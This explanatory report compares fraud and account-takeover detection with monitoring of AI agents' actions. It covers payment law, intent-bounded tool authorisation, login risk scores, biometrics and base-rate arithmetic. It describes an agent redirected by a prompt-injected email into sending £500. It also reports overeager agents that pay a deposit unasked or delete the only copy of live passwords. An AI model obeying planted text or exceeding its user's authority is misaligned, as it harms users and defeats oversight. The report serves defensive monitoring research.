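# Can monitors tell whether an AI agent's action is what its user wanted? Evidence from fraud and account-takeover detection

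## What the monitor has to decide

Fraud detection means judging from behaviour and circumstances whether a login or payment is genuine. Banks and online services have done it for decades. People now let AI agents (programs in which a language model operates other software to carry out a task) spend their money, delete their files and send their messages, and those actions need judging too. A monitor is a system that checks an action, before or after it takes effect, and decides whether to allow, challenge, delay or block it. Ideally, it would stop whatever the user did not want and let everything else through.

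Suppose that £500 leaves a customer's account one evening, for a payee she has never paid before. There are at least five ways this could have come about:

- She is booking a holiday cottage and pays the deposit herself.
- A thief has logged in as her and is paying himself.
- A caller posing as the bank's fraud team has told her that her money is in danger, and she moves it to a "safe account" that the caller controls.
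- She asked her AI agent to summarise the day's email. One message contained a line telling AI agents to send £500 to a certain account, and the agent sent it. Text planted in something an agent reads, which redirects it from the user's task, is a prompt injection.
- She asked the agent to find a cottage for August. The agent found one and paid the deposit to hold it.

The bank may have trouble telling whether she or her agent is paying for the cottage, because even the payee and the amount are the same.

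### Authenticated, authorised and wanted

An action is authenticated when credentials and checks show that the account holder, or her recognised agent, is present. UK and EU rules require payment firms to apply "strong customer authentication" when a user starts an electronic payment, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). This generally means checking two or more independent elements from three categories: something the user knows (such as a password), something she has (her phone) and something she is (her fingerprint).

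An action is authorised when the account holder gave permission that covers it. Under Britain's *Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it.

An action is wanted if the user, knowing everything relevant about it, would judge that it serves what she was trying to achieve. This definition classifies the five payments as follows.

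| How the £500 left the account | Authenticated | Authorised | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| She paid the cottage deposit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief logged in | No, though the checks may have passed | No | No |
| A caller deceived her | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planted text redirected her agent | Yes | No | No |
| Her agent went beyond the request | Yes | No | Perhaps |

A thief who has both the customer's password and her phone will pass the bank's checks, and the bank's records will look the same as if the customer had paid. Under regulation 75 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the recorded use of her card or login is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to prove that she authorised it.

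The deceived customer is a harder case because the permission is real. In 2018 Fiona Philipp and her husband sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates at the direction of a caller who claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. She sued her bank for carrying out her instructions. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lord Leggatt (2023) held for the UK Supreme Court that she had authorised the payments, so the bank had to make them promptly and was not required to consider "the wisdom or risks of its customer's payment decisions". Her payments failed only the third test, so a monitor that checked only permission would have let them through.

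A bank can also authenticate an agent without knowing what the agent is permitted to do. The "yes" in the table assumes that the bank recognises the agent and knows whose it is. Britain is still working out the rules for that. The government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which opened in July, includes a proposal on payments by agents, and Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026) identifies authentication standards and liability as the proposal's specific topics. Freshfields treats authentication and permission as separate problems for a payment firm, which must verify that the agent is legitimate and also find a way to ensure that the payment is consistent with the payer's instructions.

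Courts have long faced a version of this question. Sir Harold Reckitt gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, power to sign cheques on his account, and wrote to his bank that the power applied "without restriction". Terrington used it to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The House of Lords held that the power did not cover this, despite the letter. Leggatt draws from this and similar cases a distinction between actual authority, which depends on what the account holder and the agent agreed, and apparent authority, which protects an outsider who reasonably relied on the appearance of authority. The outsider loses that protection if they had reason for suspicion and failed to make reasonable inquiries. These cases concern dishonest people, and it is not obvious that the law applies to a program that misreads a request or follows a planted instruction. The distinction is still useful, because an agent's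 login details make it appear to have authority over the whole account, while the customer's request may have covered very little.

The cottage deposit is an overeager action, meaning that the agent went beyond what the user permitted while trying to help. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a stricter definition for software work. An action is overeager if it lies outside what the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. Their example is a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup holding the only copy of the passwords for a live system. An agent that deletes all five has tidied the folder but destroyed the passwords. Qu and colleagues class this as a failure of authorisation, separate from prompt injection and incompetence,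 because nobody attacked the agent and it had the skill for the job.

The last row has "perhaps" because the customer may be happy with the cottage. In that case she wanted the payment but had not authorised it, the reverse of the scam. In some settings, her later approval can count as authorisation. British law lets a payer consent after the payment if she and her bank have agreed to allow this. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) presents a method for reviewing transcripts of agents at work, and its scoring instructions similarly allow an expansion of the task once the user has told the agent to go ahead.

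### Where the monitor steps in

The language model inside an agent produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes how that text leads to actions. The developer supplies a list of tools, such as "search the web" or "make a payment", and specifies the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and fills in the inputs, such as £500 and the account to pay. Ordinary code then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces either another tool call, which repeats the process, or a final answer.

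So a monitor can check a payment after the tool call and before the code runs, when the payee and amount are on record but no money has moved. This is not possible for every tool. Some, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and information about these calls usually reaches the developer's program only after they have finished, so a monitor in that program can review them but not prevent them.

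Besides allowing or blocking an action, a monitor can challenge it or delay it. Challenging it means asking the user to pass an extra check, such as a code, a question or a confirmation. Delaying it means holding it while someone finds out more. Barclays used most of these responses with the Philipps. It telephoned Mrs Philipp before each of the two transfers, and paid after she confirmed them. Then the police told the bank that fraudsters had compromised her account. The bank froze it, and when she came in to send another £250,000, the transfer did not go through. British banks have since gained a clearer power to delay payments. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* explains that a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect this kind of fraud may hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order, so that it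 can contact the customer, the police or another bank. It must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it, and anything it needs from them.

Which option helps depends on what went wrong. A code sent to the customer's phone stops a thief who does not have the phone. Asking the customer directly should expose both of the agent's payments, since she knows she asked for a summary or a search. Asking helps much less when a fraudster is directing the customer, who will say yes, as Mrs Philipp did. Information from outside the conversation between bank and customer stopped Mrs Philipp's third payment, and a delay gives such information time to arrive.

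### What the user said and what the user meant

The obvious way to check an agent's action is to compare it with the user's request. Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a way of doing this in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*. They start from the mismatch between an agent's broad credential and the narrower requests it receives. An organisation that uses an agent for many jobs may have good reason to let it read, export and delete records. But if a user asks for a summary of this month's records and the agent attempts a bulk export, a check on the credential alone would not flag the export.

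They separate three things that "intent" can mean in such a system:

- Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it, in a channel the system trusts.
- Inferred intent is the software's interpretation of that request.
- Authorised intent is whatever part of the interpretation the organisation's standing rules and permissions also allow.

The customer's expressed intent is her message, "find me a cottage for August, under £900 a week". A reasonable interpretation is that the agent should search for and compare cottages for August only, with a ceiling of £900 a week, and make no payments. Her agent has permission to search, so the authorised intent is the same. A tool call that pays a deposit falls outside that intent, so the system refuses it or asks her about it, even though the agent's credential would allow the payment. The system excludes the planted line in her email at an earlier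 stage, because in Zhu and Wang's design only the user's own authenticated message can confer authority. Attachments, web pages, the results of earlier tool calls and the agent's long-term memory may inform the agent's plan, but they cannot add to what it is allowed to do.

The system writes its interpretation down as a short-lived record with explicit limits, which Zhu and Wang call an intent certificate. For the request "create a new entry for yesterday with amount 23.50", the certificate permits one draft entry, with that date, for no more than 23.50 plus a small tolerance. A call that puts in 2350 fails, and so does one with another date. The governing rule is that a request can narrow the standing permissions and never widen them:

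$$P_{\text{session}}(u) \preceq P_{\text{static}}(a)$$

Here $u$ is the user's request, $a$ is the application through which the agent acts, and $\preceq$ means "no more permissive than". Under this guarantee, the agent never gets more permissions than its credential already carried, however badly the software misreads a request. But the agent can still get more permissions than the user asked for. "Authorised intent" in this technical sense may therefore include an action that the user did not authorise, because the software produces it partly by guessing what she meant.

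Zhu and Wang tie intent to "enforceable request content rather than a user's unobservable mental state", and there are strong practical reasons to do so. A request is text with a time and a sender. Software can derive limits from it, check a tool call against those limits before anything happens, and keep a record that someone can inspect in a dispute. None of this is possible with a state of mind, which remains unobservable even after the action, as Bhatia and Neuman (2026) point out in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*. They propose that a monitor report two results separately: a firm yes or no on whether the action follows the rules, and an estimate, marked as uncertain, of whether it does what the user wanted. AP2, a protocol for purchases made by agents, divides the problem in a similar way. It uses "authenticity" to mean whether an agent's request reflects the user's true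 intent, not whether anyone has been authenticated.

People leave most of what they want unsaid. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of "fix this bug", which says too little to settle doubtful cases. Had the customer written "get me a cottage", the software would have had to guess whether that included paying a deposit, and inspecting the payment could not have settled the question. A request can also grant too much authority. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user types "read the file and follow its instructions", which gives her authority to whoever wrote the file. The method also requires access to the request, and according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

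Even a monitor with a perfect record of the request would miss the scam, because the customer who moves her money to the "safe account" says exactly what she wants done. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* instructs its reviewer to "score fidelity to the instruction, not the instruction's wisdom", which is close to Leggatt's rule for banks. Both rules are sensible for judging permission, but a monitor that follows them needs other evidence to tell whether the action was wanted.

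### Counting the errors

Any monitor will stop some legitimate actions and let some bad ones through. In an invented example, a monitor examines 10,000 actions, 100 of which are bad. It flags 278 of the 10,000, meaning that it challenges, delays or blocks them.

| | Bad | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Let through | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

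The base rate is the share of all actions that are bad, 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of bad actions that the monitor catches, 80 out of 100, or 80%, and the remaining 20% is the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that the monitor flags, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are bad, 80 out of 278, or about 29%.

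People often confuse the last two. The false-positive rate measures how often legitimate customers are flagged, while precision measures what share of the alerts a reviewer sees are correct. In this table the false-positive rate is 2%, but 198 of the 278 alerts, or about 71%, are false.

All of these figures depend on what counts as bad. The base rate here is the share of actions that are fraudulent or unauthorised, so the 100 include scam payments, which the customer authorised, and the agent's cottage deposit, even if she was pleased with it. Suppose that 40 of the 100 are scam payments and that the monitor flagged 22 of those. A bank that counted only unauthorised payments as bad would count all 40 as legitimate, which would change the figures without any change to the monitor. The base rate would fall to 0.6%, recall would rise to 58 out of 60, or 97%, and precision would drop to 58 out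 of 278, or 21%, because the 22 flagged scams would now be false alarms.

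## How a login or payment is compared with past behaviour

When a customer logs in or pays, the monitor first collects facts about the event, called features. For a login, these are usually the time, the network (IP) address and the browser's user agent string. The IP address reveals the internet provider and approximate location. The user agent string is a line of text that names the browser, the operating system and the type of device. For a payment, the monitor also collects the amount and the payee. Some services record how the customer types and moves the mouse as well.

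The monitor compares these features with the account's history and with the behaviour of all customers, then combines the comparisons into a single risk score. Services commonly use two thresholds to decide what to do with a login. They allow it if it scores below the lower threshold, block it if it scores above the upper one, and challenge it if it scores in between.

Companies rarely disclose how they calculate the score. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published the first evaluation of such a system, using LinkedIn logins. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, describe the 2016 formula as comparable to the methods used by Google, Amazon and LinkedIn, judging from how those sites behaved.

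### The risk score

Suppose that someone has entered the right password for account $u$, and that the login has features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. The monitor needs the odds that this is an attack. By Bayes' theorem, they are

$$\frac{p(\text{attack}\mid x,u)}{p(\text{legitimate}\mid x,u)}=\frac{p(x,u\mid \text{attack})}{p(x,u\mid \text{legitimate})}\times\frac{p(\text{attack})}{p(\text{legitimate})}$$

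The last fraction is the same for every login, so the service can leave it out of the score and adjust the threshold instead. The fraction before it is harder to estimate, because no service has seen enough attacks to know how often attackers try to log in to a given account with a given combination of address and browser.

Freeman and colleagues therefore simplify. They treat the features as independent, so that the probabilities multiply, and they assume that an attacker's address and browser do not depend on whose account it is. If the service also knows nothing about which addresses and browsers attackers favour, it can treat an attacker as a random draw from all logins. The score is then

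$$\text{score}=\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_1\mid u,\text{legitimate})}\times\cdots\times\frac{p(x_d)}{p(x_d\mid u,\text{legitimate})}\times\frac{p(u\mid \text{attack})}{p(u\mid \text{legitimate})}$$

Each feature has one ratio. In the first, $p(x_1)$ is the share of all logins that have the value $x_1$, such as "Norway" for the country, and $p(x_1\mid u,\text{legitimate})$ is the share of this user's legitimate logins that have it. A ratio is small when the value is much more common among the user's legitimate logins than among all logins.

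Two logins with invented numbers show how this works.

| | Share of all logins | Share of her logins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar country | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Familiar browser | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| Unfamiliar country | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar browser | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |

Without the user term at the end of the formula, the familiar login scores 0.32 × 0.125, or about 0.04, and the unfamiliar one scores 5 × 2 = 10, about 250 times as high. Because attacks are rare, a score of 10 does not mean that an attack is ten times as likely as a genuine login. A later section covers how that rarity affects the alerts.

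The user term divides the account's share of attacks by its share of logins. Without data on attacks, a service can assume that all accounts are equally likely targets. On a service with 1,000 accounts and 10,000 recorded logins, the term is 0.001/0.004, or 0.25, for a customer with 40 logins, and 0.001/0.0002, or 5, for a customer with two. The same familiar login would score about 0.01 for the frequent customer and 0.2 for the occasional one.

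A country she has never logged in from gets 0.01 because a plain count would give zero, and the formula would then divide by zero. Freeman and colleagues avoid this by reserving some probability for values nobody has seen yet. If a user has logged in nine times from nine different addresses, and the monitor allows for three unseen ones, each of the twelve gets a probability of 1/12. They also group addresses by provider and country, so that a new address at the user's usual provider looks less suspicious than one in a new country.

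The size of this allowance strongly affected how many attacks were caught. In an early version, a login from a new country was half as probable as one from a known address at the most common provider, which the researchers considered far too lenient. They then raised the assumed number of unseen addresses to match the number seen, which made each unseen address much less probable. With 10% of legitimate logins flagged in both cases, the new version caught 88% of attacks, up from 43%.

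The LinkedIn test used six months of logins as history and the next six months for evaluation. The attacks were one botnet campaign (logins from a network of hijacked computers) and a set of accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. At the same 10% false-positive rate, the best model using only the network address caught 44% of the attacks, and the best using only the browser caught 47%. A model that multiplied the two scores together caught 75%. Using the known attacks to set each term's weight raised this to 89%.

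That average covers two kinds of attack. The model caught 95% of the botnet logins but only 77% of the compromised accounts. A simpler rule, flagging any login from a new country, would have caught 99% of the botnet logins and only about 7% of the compromised accounts. LinkedIn already used the country as one of its checks, so the compromised accounts were mostly those where the thief logged in from a country the owner had used before. Tests on real attacks generally have this problem, because the confirmed cases are the ones that got past the old monitor, and they may not resemble the attacks a new one would face.

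### A year of logins at Telenor

The largest public test of the formula comes from the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, analysed 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users over a year, at a service that gave customers access to their cloud storage and bills. About 12.5 million of the attempts succeeded. The study considered four kinds of attacker, all of whom have the victim's password:

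- A naive attacker logs in from a random address somewhere in the world.
- A VPN attacker knows the victim's country and connects through an address there, using a popular browser.
- A targeted attacker also knows the victim's location, device and browser, and imitates them.
- A very targeted attacker has gathered everything available about one victim, perhaps by infecting her device.

The researchers simulated the first three attackers with addresses from failed Telenor logins that also appeared on a list of known attack addresses. They simulated the very targeted attacker by replaying 87 real account takeovers that Telenor's security team had discovered. They set the threshold to block a chosen share of attacks, then ran the legitimate logins through the system in their original order and counted the challenges.

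The table gives the median number of challenges a genuine user would have faced over twelve logins, calculated from the study's rates.

| Share of attacks blocked | Naive | VPN | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 99.5% | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 99% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 98% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

About 97% of the identified attacks came from a different country than the victim's, so the naive column covers most of what the service faced. The 87 real takeovers were much harder to separate from genuine logins. Blocking 68 of them would have meant challenging a typical user twice in twelve logins. Blocking 72 would have meant seven challenges, and blocking 78 would have meant a challenge at every login.

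Wiefling and colleagues conclude that this kind of system rarely challenges genuine users in practice, which seems too optimistic for this service. Its average user logged in only 3.8 times during the year. With a threshold that blocked at least 99% of targeted attackers, a user with four logins on record was challenged at every second login, though that is still half as often as in a system that demands a code each time.

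When 99% of VPN and targeted attackers were blocked, the average daily user had to pass a challenge at every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less often faced one almost every time. The researchers explain that more changes between infrequent visits, as when the browser updates, the customer buys a new phone or the provider assigns a new IP address. The formula's user term also contributes to the difference, because it raises the score of anyone who rarely logs in.

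Almost half of Telenor's users logged in less than once a month. To give them roughly the same experience as daily users, the service would have to lower the share of targeted attacks it blocks from 99.5% to 97%, which would let through six times as many attacks.

A cruder method is to count how many features exactly match something in the user's history. Wiefling and colleagues also tried this and found it hard to tune. Because a count of matches can take only a few values, a tiny change in the threshold cut the share of VPN attackers blocked from 96% to 53%. The ratio formula produces scores on a much finer scale, so a small change in its threshold had a small effect.

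The evidence is mixed on whether adding information about attackers helps. The full formula of Freeman and colleagues multiplies each ratio by the probability of an attack given that value, which LinkedIn estimated from the reputation of each address and browser. Without the reputation scores, the model caught 60% of compromised accounts instead of 77%. At Telenor, the researchers estimated the same probability by counting failed logins, and genuine users then faced more challenges at every level of protection. Attackers probably chose popular browsers, which made ordinary customers with those browsers look suspicious. Failed logins are also a poor record of attacks, since some presumably come from customers mistyping their passwords.

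### Spending patterns

A thief who steals a card number does not know how much the owner usually spends, how often, or with whom, so the thief's purchases tend to stand out. Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo, in *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, trace early systems for detecting card fraud to this observation.

One payment reveals little on its own, so card-fraud models keep running summaries of the account's history and compare each new payment with them. These typically include the average amount over the past month, the number of payments in the past hour, the total spent at this kind of merchant, and the time since the customer last paid this payee. The model learns how much weight to give each comparison from past payments, some of which turned out to be fraudulent.

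Suppose the customer with the holiday cottage usually spends about £40 at a time. Her £500 deposit is more than twelve times that and goes to a new payee, so both comparisons raise the score. The score would rise just as much if a thief had made the payment, or if a caller had talked her into it. The count of recent payments can expose a thief who makes eight £30 purchases in an hour, none of which would look odd alone.

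### Commands, typing and mouse movements

An attacker can rent an IP address in the victim's country, but imitating how the victim works or types should be harder. Researchers have tested for decades whether such behaviour can identify a person.

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, ran the classic experiment, using commands from about 70 people on a UNIX system, where people work largely by typing program names. They collected 15,000 commands from each person, then chose 50 people as victims and treated the other 20 as impostors, known in this field as masqueraders. Each victim's first 5,000 commands served as a profile. A colleague inserted blocks of 100 impostor commands into the rest, without telling the investigators where or how many. The investigators then tested how well six methods detected the inserted blocks.

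The simplest method relied on rare commands. Almost half of the commands in the profiles had only one user, so a command that was new to the victim and rare among other users counted as strong evidence of an impostor. Another method used the order of commands. In one case, the impostor's commands included repeated runs of three commands that the victim had used before, but never in that order. Scores rose under the methods based on order but not under those based on rare commands.

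Other researchers later used the same data, and Ben Salem and colleagues collected the results. Maxion and Townsend (2002) applied naive Bayes, a method often used to classify text. It treats each command as independent of the others, much as Freeman's formula treats login features. A later variant by Yung could also reclassify earlier blocks based on later ones.

| Method | Legitimate blocks flagged | Impostor blocks missed |
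|---|---|---|
| Rare commands | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| Order of commands | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Naive Bayes (Maxion and Townsend) | 1.3% | 38.5% |
| Naive Bayes, revised (Yung) | 1.3% | 25.0% |

Even the best of these missed a quarter of the impostor blocks, but the test was deliberately hard. The impostors were ordinary users doing their usual work, and the data contained only command names, not the files the commands acted on. A real intruder may behave more distinctively, for instance by searching an unfamiliar machine for something worth stealing. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach* tested this idea on Windows computers and reports catching every masquerader with 1.4% false positives. It used a data set collected for the study, so the result is not directly comparable with the others.

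Typing rhythm at login could also be compared with a user's past typing. Killourhy and Maxion's *Keystroke Dynamics* describes an experiment, published in 2009, in which 51 people each typed the same ten-character password 400 times over eight sessions. Software recorded how long each key stayed down and the time between keys. The researchers trained 14 detectors on each person's first 200 repetitions, then tested them on that person's last 200 and on five attempts by each of the other 50 people.

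The most accurate detector was also one of the simplest. It adds up how far each timing is from the person's average, measured against how much that timing usually varies:

$$d(t)=\sum_i \frac{|t_i-m_i|}{a_i}$$

Here $t_i$ is one timing in the new attempt, $m_i$ is the person's average for it, and $a_i$ is how much it usually varies. If someone normally holds a key for 90 milliseconds, give or take 10, then holding it for 120 adds 3 to the total.

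Studies of this kind usually report the equal-error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false-positive rate and the miss rate are the same. For this detector it was 9.6%. At that threshold, a service would reject about one in ten genuine attempts and accept about one in ten attempts by impostors who knew the password. The other detectors' equal-error rates ranged from 10% to 83%.

A recent study suggests that the error rate in everyday use is higher than 9.6%. For *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 85 people type each of 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks. Their version of the 2009 method had an equal-error rate of 21.0% when the profile and the test came from the same week. The researchers attribute the higher rate to differences in study design, such as the passwords and the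 weekly sessions, but could not tell which mattered most.

They also found that profiles go stale quickly. Across four methods, equal-error rates rose from 14.6–27.2% in the same week to 25.5–37.1% after seven weeks. When they set the threshold to admit only one impostor in a hundred, all four methods rejected most genuine attempts. Two of the methods were neural networks with limited training on data from few people, so better-trained ones might do better. More text also helps. *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic* (2020) cites a neural network with error rates under 5% when tested on 168,000 people typing freely, but a login often provides only one short password.

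Mouse movements give similar results. In *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, Li, Devlen and Hou (2026) turned short stretches of movement into pictures of the cursor's path and speed, then used image-recognition networks to tell people apart. A single stretch of 125 recorded movements was too unreliable to use, so they averaged the scores of several. Their best general approach had mean equal-error rates between 0.59% and 12.70%, depending on the data.

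The lower figure may not be reliable. The data sets were small, with 10 to 28 people each. The 0.59% came from people using their own computers, and the pictures showed where on the screen the cursor moved, so the network may have partly learned to recognise their computers. In a data set where everyone used the same mouse and monitor, the rate was 6.16%. The 12.70% came from a set that included sessions labelled as impostors' attempts on particular accounts. When the researchers instead treated each person's legitimate sessions as impostor attempts on the accounts of the other nine people in that set, the rate was 5.21%.

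### Likeness to the past

All of these methods measure how closely an event resembles the account holder's past behaviour. That is useful evidence about who is acting, but a genuine customer can depart from their past behaviour, and an impostor's actions can resemble it.

The customer in the worked example scores 10 if she flies abroad and logs in on a new laptop to pay for her cottage. A thief who learns which browser she uses and connects with it from an address in her country scores 0.04, the same as she would at home, because the browser and country are both familiar.

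Freeman and colleagues simulated a thief of this sort, who used a fake login page to collect the victim's browser details, copied them exactly, and logged in from an IP address in her country. With 10% of legitimate logins flagged, their model caught 74% of these attempts, compared with 99% for an attacker who knew only the country. Without the reputation scores, it caught 19%, not much better than the 10% that random flagging would catch. Knowing the victim's habits therefore added rather little protection, and most of it came from knowing that the addresses had a bad record.

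Some features are harder to copy, such as the time a message takes to travel from the server to the user's device and back. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono propose measuring this delay to check the user's location. It may reveal an attacker who routes traffic through the victim's city but is physically somewhere else. Criminals also sell and use forged device profiles, which a later section covers.

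Genuine customers' behaviour keeps changing. In the command experiment, false alarms often came in long runs, which would be expected if people had moved on to a new task. A monitor can adapt by adding recent behaviour to the profile, but it then risks adding an impostor's behaviour too. Schonlau and colleagues avoided this by adding only behaviour that looked safe, but this made one of their methods worse, because its profile narrowed with each update until normal variation started to look like an intrusion.

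Comparison with the past is weakest when the account holder, or someone she trusts, is the one acting. A customer who pays a scammer from her own phone at home has an ordinary login, and only the amount and the payee might look strange. Ben Salem and colleagues make a similar point about "traitors", people who misuse access they legitimately have. Lord Terrington, the solicitor who bought a Rolls-Royce with his client's money, would be an example. Profiling may not reveal such people, because they can do harm while behaving normally. An AI agent may also leave none of the customer's typing or mouse movements to compare, a problem discussed in a later section.

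The same survey observes that most of the research on commands "failed to reveal or clarify the user's intent". A payment history doesn't reveal intent either. It can show that a customer has never paid £500 for a holiday cottage before, but not whether she has decided to take a holiday.

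## Why most alerts are false when fraud is rare

The invented monitor in the first section had a precision of 29% when 1% of the actions it examined were bad. Payment fraud is much rarer. If the same monitor examined European card payments, about 1 in 170 of its alerts would be real.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Let $b$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. Out of $N$ actions, $bN$ are bad, and the monitor flags $rbN$ of them. The other $(1-b)N$ are legitimate, and it flags $f(1-b)N$ of those. Precision is the number of real alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and $N$ cancels:

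$$\text{precision}=\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}$$

This is Bayes' theorem applied to an alert. Dividing the real alerts by the false ones gives the same result as odds, which are easier to work with:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{r}{f}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds that an action is bad before anyone has checked it. The second is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a bad action than a legitimate one. In the invented example, the odds start at 1 to 99. Dividing the monitor's 80% recall by its 2% false-positive rate gives 40, which raises the odds to 40 to 99, so about 29% of flagged actions are bad.

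### How rare payment fraud is

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* has the fullest European figures, compiled from data that payment firms must submit. In 2024, about 17 million of 111 billion card payments (0.015%) were fraudulent. For credit transfers, which move money from one bank account to another, the rate was 0.002% for the year and 0.003% for the second half.

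By value, the fraud rate is 0.033% for cards and 0.001% for credit transfers. The rate by value equals the rate by number multiplied by the average fraudulent payment and divided by the average payment. The average fraudulent card payment was €76 and the average card payment was €36, so the rate by value is roughly double the rate by number. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155, while the average transfer was €5,370, partly because companies use transfers for large sums, so the rate by value is less than half the rate by number. A monitor judges payments one at a time, so its precision depends on the rate by number.

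These averages combine kinds of payment with very different fraud rates. Card payments made remotely, mostly online, had a fraud rate of 0.068%, 22 times the rate for those made in person. The base rate also depends on what counts as fraud. In 71% of fraudulent credit transfers, the criminal had manipulated the customer into paying. A monitor that looked only for transfers made by the criminals themselves would face a base rate less than a third as high.

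Confirmed fraud figures also understate how much fraud criminals attempt, because they cover only payments that went through, not attempts that banks blocked. They miss some successful fraud as well. Payment firms don't have to investigate whether a refunded direct debit was fraudulent, and thirteen countries reported no direct-debit fraud at all. Victims of scams may also take months to realise what has happened. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study of authorised payment scams for Britain's payments regulator, 15% of scams take more than six months to report.

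### A good monitor with mostly false alerts

Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is far better than the login systems in the previous section. The table shows how it would perform on ten million payments of each kind, assuming a base rate of 0.0025% for credit transfers.

| | Card payments | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,500 | 250 |
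| Fraudulent payments flagged | 1,350 | 225 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 12% | 2% |

For half of the card alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.0135%, or one false alarm in about 7,400 legitimate payments. For credit transfers it would have to fall to 0.00225%, or one in about 44,000.

If the monitor caught every fraudulent card payment, its precision would rise only from 12% to 13%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to 21%.

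Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that looks for computer break-ins. He imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions that each affect ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million, or 0.002%, about the same as for European credit transfers. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 legitimate records, about two-thirds of the alerts would be real. Cutting recall to 70% would lower the share of real alerts only to 58%. Allowing one false alarm per 1,000 legitimate records would lower it to 2%, even with perfect recall.

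Recall cannot exceed 100%, so a detector that already catches 70% of intrusions can improve the odds that an alert is real by a factor of at most 1.4 by catching more. False-positive rates, however, can differ by factors of a thousand. Axelsson concluded that people should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to detect, not with the number of harmless events. He applied this standard to published tests and found that some detectors came close to meeting it, but several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

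The arithmetic is sound, but it makes recall look less important than it is. Recall determines how much fraud gets through. It also affects the odds that an alert is real, which are a tenth as high for a monitor that catches 9% of fraud as for one that catches 90% with the same false-positive rate. Axelsson's requirement that at least half of alerts be real is a judgement based on studies of people who run power stations and factories, because he found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of each one, which the next section covers.

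The worked example is limited by its use of confirmed fraud as the base rate. That rate suits a new monitor that checks only payments the existing monitors have passed, but a bank's first monitor also checks the fraud attempts it will block. If it catches 90% of attempts and 0.015% of card payments still turn out to be fraudulent, attempts must make up about 0.15% of payments, and 57% of its alerts are real. For credit transfers, the same correction raises the share of real alerts from 2% to 18%, so most alerts would still be false.

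### What payment firms publish

Few firms publish figures that can be compared with this arithmetic. Frontier Economics asked British payment firms how much disruption their scam controls cause, but the firms did not provide comparable data on false-positive rates or on how many legitimate payments they delayed.

Pay.UK, which operates Britain's main bank payment systems, ran a trial in which three companies searched past payments for fraud, including scams, that the banks' own checks had missed. Visa (2024), one of the three, reports that they found 40% of it on average and that Visa found 54%. It gives the average "false positive rate" as 5:1, which presumably means five false alarms for each real one. If so, about 17% of alerts were real. At a base rate of 0.0025%, the false-positive rate in this report's sense would be 0.005%, a twentieth of the rate in the worked example. Keeping false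 alarms this low meant missing 60% of the fraud. These are a vendor's figures from historical data, and results on live payments could be worse.

*How we built it*, written around 2023 by the payment company Stripe, reports that its fraud monitor, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. About one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so even if Radar blocked all fraud, it would block about as many legitimate payments as fraudulent ones. Stripe doesn't say what share of fraud Radar blocks, but if it were 90%, about 47% of blocked payments would be fraudulent. The 0.1% doesn't include legitimate payments that Radar sends for extra checks.

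### Why more signals may add little

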